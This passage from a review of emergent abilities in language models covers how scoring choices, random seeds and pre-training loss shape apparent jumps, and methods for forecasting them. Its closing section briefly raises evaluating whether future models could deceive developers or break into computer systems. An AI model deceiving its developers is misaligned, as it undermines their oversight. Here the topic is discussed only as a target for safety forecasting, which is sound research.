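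Under this formula, small improvements in accuracy per step can also produce large practical gains. Sinha and colleagues calculate the longest task that a model completes with 50% probability as ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it extends the longest task from about 69 steps to about 690. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a chain of 196 dependent tool calls. A chain of that length would succeed 14% of the time at 99% accuracy per step and 82% of the time at 99.9%.

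Other researchers have moved towards partial credit because an all-or-nothing score hides partial progress. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that under such a score, an agent that finishes eight of ten subtasks gets the same result as one that finishes a single subtask. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long computer tasks, replaced its predecessor's pass-or-fail scoring with partial credit for checkpoints, which average 27.25 per task. An agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would pass 90% of them on average but complete only about 6% of the tasks.

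The choice of score can even change which system ranks first. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports an agent that scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on partial credit across 67 tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, but completed fewer of those tasks in full (50.75% against 52.24%). That is a difference of one task, and the two systems did not run under matched conditions, so neither ranking is strong evidence of which system is better.

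The hurdle argument shows that jumps matter in practice. A user who needs the whole answer experiences a sudden change, even if the probability of each token rose gradually. But the argument doesn't support the claim that something inside the model changed suddenly, since the athlete's legs in the analogy improved gradually.

### What partial credit rewards

A smooth score is informative only if a better score means progress towards the ability in question. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Koyejo defended partial credit and proposed checking how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. The article adds that 376 seems a far better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34.

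Edit distance, however, doesn't measure how close an answer is in value. If each digit is a token, 376 and 978 are both one edit away from the correct answer, 378, although the first is off by 2 and the second by 600. If the correct answer is 1,000, then 999 is off by only 1 but needs four edits, the most a three-digit answer could need. Wei objects that any rule for giving partial credit on such questions is arbitrary.

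Partial credit can also reward the wrong method. A model that adds each column of digits separately and never carries would get the last digit of every sum right and each of the others right about half of the time. Learning this shortcut would improve the model's edit distance considerably, but its answers would stay wrong on nearly every sum that needs a carry. The model might then switch suddenly to a different method even though its edit distance improves smoothly.

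Log probability has a similar weakness. A model can raise the probability of the right answer without any ability to add, by learning that answers to addition problems consist of digits or that they are about four digits long. A smooth early improvement therefore shows that the model learned something that improves the score, but finding out what it learned takes further work.

### Smooth scores found afterwards

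Researchers who already know where a jump occurred can search for a score that removes it. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, and that in this sense the abilities remain unpredictable. Barak adds that for many real tasks, nobody knows how to divide the task into simpler, predictable parts before a model has solved it.

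This objection is weaker for arithmetic than for open-ended reasoning. Edit distance and the Brier score were well established before Schaeffer and colleagues used them, and BIG-bench already included the Brier score. A numerical answer also divides naturally into digits. By contrast, researchers had to work out how the finished network solved modular addition before they could define the internal measures that revealed its hidden progress.

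With 39 metrics to choose from, people on either side of the debate can find one that gives a curve the shape they expect, whether a jump or a smooth rise. Choosing the metric before looking at the results would help. The checks proposed in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) would also help: replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible, separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

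If the loss on a task's own answers fell steadily through the supposed jump, the jump in accuracy isn't evidence of an abrupt change in the model, even if researchers measured the loss only afterwards. Whether the loss would have given advance warning of the jump is a separate question about forecasting.

### In-context curves with continuous scores

The scoring critique was originally about model size, but the same algebra applies to the number of examples in a prompt. If each example raises *p* by the same amount, exact match on a long answer will rise slowly at first and then faster. Exact-match scoring delays a rise and can't create an early one, so it doesn't explain why GPT-3 gained most from the first example on the task of removing stray punctuation.

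The critique applies much less to the graph-tracing experiment, which scores the total probability a model puts on valid next words. That score involves one token and has no pass mark. In Alpay and Alakkad's terms, the answer has a single field, so exact match and graded credit give the same score and the curve isn't compressed. They also prove that a continuous score can't turn sufficiently small changes in a model's confidence into a large jump.

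Even with a continuous score, the shape of the curve can depend on whether it plots probability or log loss. As with the power law for in-context log loss, improvements that shrink on one scale can appear to accelerate on the other. Both descriptions are accurate. Probability is the natural scale for describing what the model will do next, while its logarithm is closer to a measure of accumulated evidence.

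A real kink would appear at the same number of examples on both scales. Plotting the graph-tracing results on both would therefore test Park and colleagues' breakpoint. If the bend moved or disappeared under log loss, the curve was probably a smooth rise to which they had fitted two lines.

Even a continuous score can require several things to go right at once. In one of their coin-flip tests, Bigelow and colleagues scored the model by the total probability it gave to six-flip continuations that matched the pattern. If the probability of each correct flip rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the probability of the right run of six would rise from 26% to 53%. Part of the sharp move towards near-certain repetition could therefore come from multiplying six probabilities. This doesn't explain the sudden switches in the version where the model judged whether the flips were random, because that version asked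 for a single answer.

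## Jumps that remain on continuous measures

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic and several LaMDA tasks with continuous measures, the jumps in performance disappeared. Later experiments on other models and tasks showed late or abrupt rises even on continuous measures.

### Models compared by loss instead of size

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots test results against pre-training loss (the log loss averaged over the training text) instead of model size. Size is a poor guide to what a model has learned, because a small model trained on a lot of good text can beat a much larger one.

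The researchers trained three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of the same mixture of English and Chinese, and tested a snapshot about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each. The twelve tests covered six kinds of task in both languages, from reading comprehension to school mathematics.

On each test, snapshots of all three sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On these, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 11%. None of the 28 smaller models showed a clear rise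 on these four tests.

Exams and word problems share a threshold, which is surprising. Du and colleagues suggest that these tests are harder than the other eight. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation, because scores on a reading test with similar prompts rose from the start. The evidence for the threshold also comes from only three training runs. Loss predicted scores in two other model families, LLaMA and Pythia, but the researchers couldn't look for the threshold there because the largest Pythia model never scored above chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and the LLaMA paper had no suitable curves.

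### Two continuous scores for the same exams

Du and colleagues rescored the MMLU and C-Eval results using the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This probability stayed at chance until the loss fell to the same threshold, and then rose. The score has no pass/fail cutoff, and a model can't raise it by guessing more cautiously. The correct answers are spread evenly over the four options, so a model that ignores the question averages 25% however it divides its probability.

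The Brier score, by contrast, began to improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the four options. A model that ignores the question scores 1.5 on average if it always puts full confidence in option A, and 0.75 if it gives each option 25%. An improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 can therefore come just from becoming less overconfident, and the models did no better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold.

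Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had found smooth Brier curves. They calculated that only the largest model did better than chance, but this result depends on a guess about how Schaeffer's team had scaled the scores. If they are right, the smooth curves don't show that smaller models had begun to learn the tasks. That wouldn't prove a jump, though, because a smooth curve can also cross the chance level between two models.

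They made a related objection to a study by Xia and colleagues, which found that the probability of correct options rose smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. The probability of incorrect options also rose, and the two diverged only at the end of training. A model that gets better at English may assign a higher probability to every well-formed answer without getting better at choosing between them. The loss on correct answers can therefore fall smoothly even if the ability the test is meant to measure starts to develop late.

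### What a bend against loss shows

Based on these results, Du and colleagues proposed a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss. They write the score, rescaled so that chance is zero, as

score = *f*(*L*) if *L* < η, and 0 otherwise

Here *L* is the loss, η is the threshold, and *f* increases as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training text, they take loss to depend on the number of weights *N* as

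*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α

where *L*∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach, and *N*₀ and α are positive constants. The ability then appears at the size

*N* = *N*₀ · (η − *L*∞)^(−1/α)

This helps explain why thresholds in model size have moved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that η is 2.2, α is 0.3 and *L*∞ is 1.7. If more training text lowers *L*∞ to 1.6, the required model size falls by almost half. But η isn't universal. Du and colleagues warn that losses aren't directly comparable between models that are trained on different text or divide text into tokens differently.

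Like the 2022 definition, this one doesn't require the change to be fast. The gradual climb these definitions describe has at most a kink and might be smooth. The next table compares two invented scores, one with a kink at a loss of 2.2 and one that is smooth. For the smooth score, the share of questions the model knows triples with every 0.1 fall in loss, and the model guesses the rest.

| Pre-training loss | Score with a corner | Smooth score |
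|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 25% | 25.1% |
| 2.3 | 25% | 25.4% |
| 2.2 | 25% | 26.1% |
| 2.1 | 35% | 28.4% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 35.1% |
| 1.9 | 55% | 55.4% |

On a graph, the smooth score would also appear to rise above chance at around 2.2. The sampling error at chance is about 0.4 points on MMLU, which has 14,042 test questions, and about 1.2 points on C-Eval, which has 1,346, so the early part of the smooth rise would be hard to detect. Du and colleagues do not test whether a curve with a corner fits better than a smooth one. Their results show that the late start on these two exams isn't an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, but they don't show that anything in the models changed abruptly.

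### One model trained from many random starts

Training starts from random weights and presents the text in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so changing it gives a different run of the same model on the same data. Most studies of model size train only one model at each size, so it is unclear whether a jump comes from the size or the seed.

For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster of runs that had learned the skill and another of runs that hadn't. This can produce a jump if, for example, every run scores either 10% or 90% and larger models are more likely to succeed.

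| Relative size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 26% | 10% |
| 4 | 40% | 42% | 10% |
| 8 | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| 16 | 80% | 74% | 90% |
| 32 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

The average rises by at most 16 points from one size to the next, while the most common score jumps by 80. A researcher who trained one model at each size would see a single clean jump about 55% of the time, at a size that dep

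ends partly on luck. In nearly all other cases, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded.

On this account, each jump reflects a real difference between two trained models, but the model size at which it happens isn't a fixed threshold for learning the skill.

### Adding forty-digit numbers

In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote their answers in reverse order and received hints about which digits belonged together. The team varied the number of layers from 1 to 12, and separately the number of attention heads per layer, training with 200 random seeds at each size.

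At many model sizes, exact-match accuracy across runs fell into a high cluster and a low cluster. The most common score rose sharply at a certain size, but the average score rose more gradually. The share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs also rose more gradually, except for a sharp change between two and three layers.

A second task was to count from one number to another. The team trained models from 250 random seeds at each size on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. With the same data and settings, performance jumped suddenly as model size increased for one seed and followed an almost straight line for another. These two seeds were the most extreme of the 250, so the clusters are better evidence than the contrast between the two seeds. Zhao and colleagues also point out that reusing a seed at a different model size doesn't produce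 related starting weights.

Two clusters in accuracy don't prove that there are two kinds of run, because converting log odds to probability can create both clusters by itself. For example, if the log odds of a correct answer varied between runs in a single bell curve, centred on even odds with a standard deviation of 3, about 23% of runs would score below 10% and another 23% would score above 90%. The rest would be spread thinly in between.

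Zhao and colleagues therefore used a continuous measure based on log loss. For each answer, they took the highest loss on any single token, given the correct tokens before it, and averaged these maximums across answers. They used the highest loss because one bad token ruins a long answer but barely affects its average loss. In a 40-token answer with a probability of 0.99 on every token, both the average and the highest loss are 0.01. If one probability drops to 0.1, the average loss rises to 0.07 and the highest to 2.30.

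When measured by log loss, the addition runs still formed two clusters at the sizes where the clusters in accuracy were clearest. Log loss has no upper limit, so it doesn't squeeze failed runs together as accuracy does, and a cluster among them is harder to dismiss as an artefact. The counting results were less clear, because even where the clusters were most distinct, the failed runs formed only a broad bump in a long tail.

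### Where luck stops being enough

Some models were too small to succeed with any random seed. On the counting task, single-layer models handled sequences of the trained length almost perfectly but failed on longer ones, however many attention heads they had. On addition, successful runs appeared abruptly when models reached three layers or two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only in models well above that size.

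This partly supports the older view that greater size can make an ability possible, though the size needed is smaller than a study with one run per size would suggest. Layers come in whole numbers, so no model between two and three layers could make the change more gradual.

Average scores can also fall as models get larger because fewer training runs succeed, which can't be seen from a single run. On the counting task, widening a four-layer model first lowered the average score and then raised it. The average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving throughout.

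The chance that a training run learns a rule often changes smoothly in these experiments, but it can also jump. In a grammar task, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples consistent with two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other, which is correct in English, moves the verb of the main clause. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the second rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The researchers varied the share of other training sentences with the embedded clauses that favour the correct rule. When that share reached 10%, average accuracy on sentences that distinguish the rules jumped from near zero to about 80%. Individual runs at that share scored either 0% or 80–100%, so the chance of learning the correct rule had jumped too.

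### Partly reset language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues partly reset existing ones. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5 and 1.5 billion-weight Qwen2.5 models with random values, then trained each whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions. The main text gives 80 resets for each mixture, but an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

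| Share of MMLU questions in the training mixture | MMLU accuracy of the 0.5-billion-weight model |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Above 20% | All runs around or above 25% |

With 10% MMLU questions, the runs also formed separate clusters on log loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (*p* < 0.001). Their losses on the training text formed a single smooth cluster. With the same share of MMLU questions, all runs of the larger model scored around or above 25%. The larger model went through its data five times and the smaller one only twice, so size may not explain the whole difference.

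A score near zero is far below chance, so these models weren't giving valid answers. The clusters differ mainly in whether the model had relearned to answer with one of the four options. That is a real difference in behaviour, but a much smaller achievement than acquiring the knowledge the exam tests. All the runs also started with the same trained lower layers, so the experiment shows the effect of luck on repairing a damaged model, not on training one from scratch.

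The MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found is a different kind of change. Before reaching it, their models scored 25%, which is chance on four-option questions, and the continuous score measured whether the models preferred the correct option.

### Jumps within a single training run

The Pythia family of open models allows a test without any reset, because its developers trained several sizes from different seeds and saved snapshots during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one task, the prompt contained a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply.

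All ten runs at the two largest sizes solved this task by the end of training, while some runs of smaller models never did. Larger models also solved it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds. In one run of a 410-million-weight model, the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 within a short interval, according to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post about the research. After the earliest part of training, the snapshots are 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the run.

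As with in-context curves, plotting probability instead of log loss can hide early progress. If the probability rose from 0.001% to 1% during the flat stretch, the curve would barely rise, although the log loss would fall from 11.5 to 4.6. The final rise to 60% would lower the loss only from 4.6 to 0.5. A plot of log loss would show whether the model was improving during the flat stretch.

The evidence from inside the model is more informative. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of selected heads from the snapshot just after the jump and inserted them into the one just before it, which recovered most of the gain. For the copying task, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the number to be copied, as in an induction circuit. The researchers chose the heads that raised the probability most on the same prompt they used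 for the test, so a test on new prompts would be stricter.

The jump came at different times for different prompts from the same task. In the models with 410 million weights, the 16 most important heads for two prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Averaging over many prompts could therefore hide the jumps.

Researchers trained small transformers on a task in which each output bit depends on a fixed subset of the 16 input bits. The loss on each output bit stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, at a different time for each bit. Nudging the attention heads towards the correct input bits removed the flat stretch. When each output bit depended on eight inputs, models without this nudge made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while models with it learned the task in under 1,000. The task was much easier when each output bit depended on three inputs,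 which can be chosen from 16 in only 560 ways, compared with 12,870 for eight. The difficulty seems to be finding the right inputs rather than using them.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each attention head searches for the pattern separately, which could explain why the chance of success rises smoothly with size. If each head had an independent 5% chance of finding it, at least one would succeed 34% of the time in a model with 8 heads, 81% with 32 heads and 99.9% with 128. Adding heads improved learning on their artificial tasks, although very small heads learned more slowly on one task. Their evidence from language models covers simple skills in models with fewer than half a billion weights.

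### Equal loss, unequal abilities

The results from many seeds seem to contradict those of Du and colleagues. If models with the same loss have the same abilities, runs that reach similar losses from different seeds should perform alike. But Zhao and colleagues found that the MMLU scores of runs with similar training losses formed separate clusters, and Pythia runs of the same size had similar losses but could solve different tasks.

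Averaging may reconcile the findings. An exam such as MMLU draws on many pieces of knowledge and skills. If each model acquires these at partly random times, the differences largely cancel out over thousands of questions, and the score can follow the overall loss closely. On a task that depends on one skill, such as copying a string, these differences don't cancel out. Averaging would not explain the clusters on MMLU in the reset models, but those came from a failure to give valid answers, which affects every question at once. Du and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and training length, so they couldn't measure how much results varied by chance.

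### A transition in a very small model

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) claimed to find an abrupt change in a transformer with only 3.6 million weights. They trained it to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds and 600 passes through the text. They regularly had it generate 30,000 characters. Between passes 230 and 250, several measures changed together. The number of different misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply, and the average length of correct words began to rise from about 1.5 letters to 2.5.

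They also divided the output into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and calculated the index of dispersion

*D* = variance of the counts / mean of the counts

For rare, independent events, *D* is close to 1. For correct words, *D* fell from near 1 to below 1, and for incorrect words it did the opposite. Hong and Hong interpret this as a change from scattered successes to regular, structured use of words.

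However, *D* would behave this way even if the words had no such structure. If each word is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the count of correct words in a window has mean 21*p* and variance 21*p*(1 − *p*), so *D* = 1 − *p*. For incorrect words, *D* = *p*. As accuracy rises from 10% to 90%, *D* falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones. The two measures are not independent evidence, because the counts of correct and incorrect words in a window always add up to 21.

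Hong and Hong argued that continuous measures answer the critique by Schaeffer and colleagues. But they counted a word as correct only if it appeared in the training text, which is an all-or-nothing test. Their software also normally chose the most probable character each time, so a tiny change in probability could change the output. The training and validation losses, which depend directly on the model's probabilities, changed smoothly. So the scoring critique explains the result at least as well as a phase transition does. An abrupt change in one skill is still possible despite the smooth losses, but their measures don't establish it.

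### How much of the scoring critique survives

Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that performance on each token improves smoothly as models grow. The addition runs are the clearest counterexample, because runs of the same size formed separate clusters even when scored by log loss. A single series of models could therefore jump from one cluster to the other between two sizes, whatever the metric. This contradicts the claim in Schaeffer and colleagues' preprint that emergent abilities result from the choice of metric alone, but not the more cautious claim in their conference version.

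The mathematics of exact match still holds, and so does the finding that edit distance rose smoothly on GPT-3's arithmetic. None of the later experiments retrained GPT-3 or LaMDA from different seeds, so they can't show how much chance contributed to those families' jumps. Zhao and colleagues cite Schaeffer and colleagues as saying that 8% of the BIG-bench breakthroughs remain emergent. That figure appears to come from subtracting the 92% of apparent jumps that occurred under two particular metrics, but a jump under another metric hasn't necessarily survived rescoring with a continuous one.

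The results from many seeds also create a problem for the 2022 definition, which requires an ability to be absent in smaller models. If one run in five at some size acquires a skill, a single run has an 80% chance of lacking it, and ten runs have about an 11% chance of all lacking it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* concludes, in its plain-language summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, that nobody should rely on a single model to judge what models of its size can do.

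## Whether a jump can be forecast from weaker models

How abrupt a jump was and whether anyone could have foreseen it are separate questions. Several teams have tried to answer the second by predicting stronger models' results from those of weaker ones.

### What a smooth curve implies

The BIG-bench paper shows seven tasks on which accuracy turned sharply upwards at some model size while the log probability of the correct answer rose smoothly. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about what to conclude from such results.

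People who think jumps can be forecast point out that accuracy and log probability are measured on the same questions. If both improve, the simplest explanation is a single gradual improvement that shows up later in accuracy. A forecaster could then use the length of the answers, the definition of success, and how much the model's preference for the right answer varies between questions to estimate when accuracy will rise.

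Sceptics reply that a smooth loss can hide an abrupt internal change. For example, the formation of induction heads, which help a model copy earlier text, left only a small bump in the training loss, because that loss was averaged over all kinds of text and copying is a small part of predicting text. On passages where copying helps, the loss improved along with the behaviour. The example is therefore a good reason not to forecast from overall loss, but a weaker reason to distrust forecasts from the loss on a task's own answers. Parity is a stronger example for the sceptics, because the early signal was in the network's weights while accuracy stayed at 50%.

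The sceptics' better argument is that the plots covered tasks on which accuracy had jumped. If log probability rises just as smoothly on tasks where accuracy never moves, a forecaster can't use a smooth rise to identify which tasks are about to jump. Someone could test this by shuffling the log-probability curves and asking another person to match them to the accuracy curves. The matching may be hard, because in plots by Wei and colleagues the log probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together and separated only at a little over 10²² FLOPs. Below that point, a rising curve for the right answer was little evidence that the model was starting to favour it over wrong ones.

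Some of the optimists claimed only that the trend in weaker models shows whether an ability is coming, not when. Even that claim can't be tested without a comparison with tasks where performance stays flat. One optimist proposed a fair test of the stronger claim that the trend also shows when the ability will appear. A forecaster would see only the small models' results and use them to predict the large models' results.

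### Successes too rare for a small test

Researchers have to measure a success rate before they can extrapolate it. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 10,000 attempts. In 100 attempts, it has a 99% chance of scoring zero, the same as a model with no ability at all. In 100,000 attempts, it succeeds about ten times, give or take three. The table shows the chance of at least one success.

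| True success rate | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A model that scores zero on a small test may still succeed at the task occasionally. For example, a model with a true success rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

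Detecting an ability also takes fewer attempts than measuring it well enough to extrapolate. The relative error of an estimated success rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of successes, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 successes. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, that requires about a million attempts, which is practical only when a program can check the answers, as with code or arithmetic.

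Repeated attempts don't help much with four-option multiple-choice questions, because guessing already succeeds 25% of the time and a weak model's ability shows up only as a small excess over that. An excess of one percentage point needs about 7,500 different questions to be two standard errors above chance. Asking the same 100 questions 75 times each isn't enough, because the model may favour the right letter on a few of them by chance.

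### The forecast of GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4, and described it in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the problem's automatic checks. OpenAI assumed that

−(average of ln pass rate) = α · *C*^(−*k*)

where *C* is training computation and α and *k* are positive constants that it fitted to smaller models. Those models had used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished.

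A hypothetical example shows how researchers can use such a law to make a forecast from tiny success rates. Suppose every problem has the same pass rate, and each tenfold increase in computation cuts the left-hand side of the equation by 30%.

| Relative computation | −ln pass rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 6.45 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 4.51 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 4.2% |
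| 10,000 | 2.21 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 1.55 | 21% |

In a test of 100 attempts, the first three models would typically score 0, 0 and 1, which is too little information to extrapolate from. Accurate measurements of the same three models are enough to find the 30% rule and predict the 21% that comes after another thousandfold increase.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It plotted the result for one group of 23 problems, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that the predictions for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI gave no numerical error for the groups, so this forecast is hard to compare with later ones.

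The method has two limits. First, it forecasts an average of logarithms, which can differ greatly from the average score that users see. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its ordinary average is 45%, but the pass rate that corresponds to the average logarithm is 3%. Second, the method works only on problems that the small models sometimes solve. If a small model fails every sampled attempt at a problem, the logarithm of its measured pass rate is minus infinity. OpenAI excluded such problems, which are the ones on which a later success would look most like a jump.

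The same report gives an example of a trend that reversed. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out, earlier models had got worse as they grew. GPT-4 did very well, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the sampling idea in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their method, PassUntil, draws answers from the model until it has succeeded a set number of times, then divides the successes by the attempts. It therefore spends most of its samples on the problems where success is rarest. Using smaller models, they predicted the code-generation score of a model with 2.4 billion weights before training it, and reported a deviation of only 0.05%. However, the model was small and the researchers had designed it themselves.

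Even with these fine measurements, performance on some tasks improved faster than the usual scaling formula allows. So coarse measurement explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly, but performance can still accelerate in a way that a curve fitted to small models would not predict.

### Wrong answers that compete

Coding forecasts have an advantage over forecasts of multiple-choice scores, because a program is tested without being compared to other answers. A multiple-choice result depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced this effect through five model families and twelve benchmarks.

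The score comes from the model's probabilities in steps. The model first gives the right answer some probability out of everything it could write. The researcher then discards everything except the listed options and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. Finally, the answer counts as right if its share is the largest. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the relationship with training computation weakened along the way. Here is an invented question on which that happens:

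| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 2% | 6% |
| Probabilities of the three wrong options | 1%, 1%, 1% | 8%, 2%, 2% |
| Right option's share of the four | 40% | 33% |
| Result | correct | incorrect |

The larger model gives the right option three times the probability but still gets the question wrong, because one wrong option gained more. A forecaster who tracked only the right option would have predicted an improvement. A better forecast requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options too, which can rise and fall as models grow. This also explains part of the dispute over the smooth curves, since the log probability of the right answer leaves out the wrong options.

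Such failures are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that in 39% of cases, performance on a task followed a simple trend as pre-training loss fell. In the other cases, performance fell, changed direction, fluctuated without a clear trend or jumped. Small changes in the experimental setup could also change the trend. The paper assessed how well trends fitted the data, not how well they forecast one particular future model, so its figure isn't an error rate comparable with OpenAI's. But the result suggests that published successes are a poor guide to how well a forecast on a new task will do.

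### Fine-tuning weaker models

All these methods need some trace of the ability in the weaker models. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a way to forecast when models will succeed at a task on which every available model still scores about as well as guessing. They noticed that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task, makes the ability appear in weaker models than prompting does, and that more examples make it appear in weaker models still. If the shift is regular, researchers can measure it in weak models and work backwards to estimate how capable a model must be to do the task with prompting alone.

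Like Du and colleagues, they used pre-training loss as the measure of how strong a model is. They described performance as flat down to some loss *E* and then rising in a straight line:

performance = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

Here *L* is the model's loss, *B* is the score at chance and *A* is the slope. They then let the position of the corner depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

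*E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)^α + *C*

Snell and colleagues fitted all the constants together, then set *D* to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to get the forecast. Their formula has a corner built in, as do the two-line fits to the graph-tracing curves. They chose this form because the corner gives them a definite point to predict.

They used training snapshots of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights, and tested them on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). At the same loss, the three sizes behaved alike both before and after fine-tuning. The method therefore takes fairly little compute, because snapshots from a single training run can stand in for a series of models.

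On all four tests, the predicted corner was within 0.1 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) of the true one, and often much closer. In the best cases, the forecast used only models trained with a quarter of the computation at which the ability appeared.

An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in computation, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's loss is 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value, and that each tenfold increase in computation removes 30% of that excess. Lowering the loss by 0.1 nats would then take about 14 times the computation, so a forecast that was off by the full 0.1 would miss by more than the fourfold lead it was meant to give. The method's practical value therefore depends on the tests where the error was much smaller.

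The extrapolation is also sensitive to α. Suppose the corner is at a loss of 2.11 with 500 fine-tuning examples and at 2.23 with 5,000. The formula can fit both points with either α = 1 or α = 2. For a prompt of five examples, it predicts a corner at 1.87 with α = 1 and at 1.98 with α = 2, a difference of about 0.11 nats. Measurements with few fine-tuning examples reduce this ambiguity, so Snell and colleagues gave the most weight to the smallest sets, often of a few hundred examples, and reported a range of likely corners as well as a single best estimate. For GSM8K and MMLU, the range had a peak near the true corner and a moderately long tail.

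The sceptics' point about selection applies here too. The researchers chose tests on which larger open models had already succeeded, so their four successes don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. The snapshots used for the forecast also came from one training run, and results on some tasks vary a good deal with the random seed.

Still, this comes closest to what people called for in the 2022 debate, because it uses only models that score at chance to predict the point at which stronger ones will score above it. Snell and colleagues also found that MMLU and CommonsenseQA scores began to improve late even on a continuous, probability-based measure. On such tests, switching to a smoother score wouldn't have given the early warning that fine-tuning did.

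### Abilities that nobody tests

For every forecast described so far, researchers already had the test questions, a rule for marking the answers and results from weaker models. Safety evaluators often have none of these. They may want to know whether a future model could deceive its developers or break into a computer system, and the worst surprise would be an ability that nobody had thought to test for.

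A forecaster can extrapolate overall loss to predict that the next model's loss will be lower, but not which new abilities will come with it. A comment that opens *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer's* calls extrapolation from perplexity (another way of expressing log loss) "a precise answer to the wrong question". It contrasts this with Go, where a player's Elo rating measures winning, the actual goal. No such rating measures what people are worried about in language models.

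One proposal for forecasting a dangerous ability that someone has already thought of is to write examples of the behaviour and track the log probability that successive models assign to them. A steady rise would be a warning, and a rise that suddenly reversed might be one too. The method is easy to try but has several problems.

- A model that writes better English gives more probability to any well-written text, including a description of a deception. The useful figure is how much faster that probability grows than the probability of similar harmless text.
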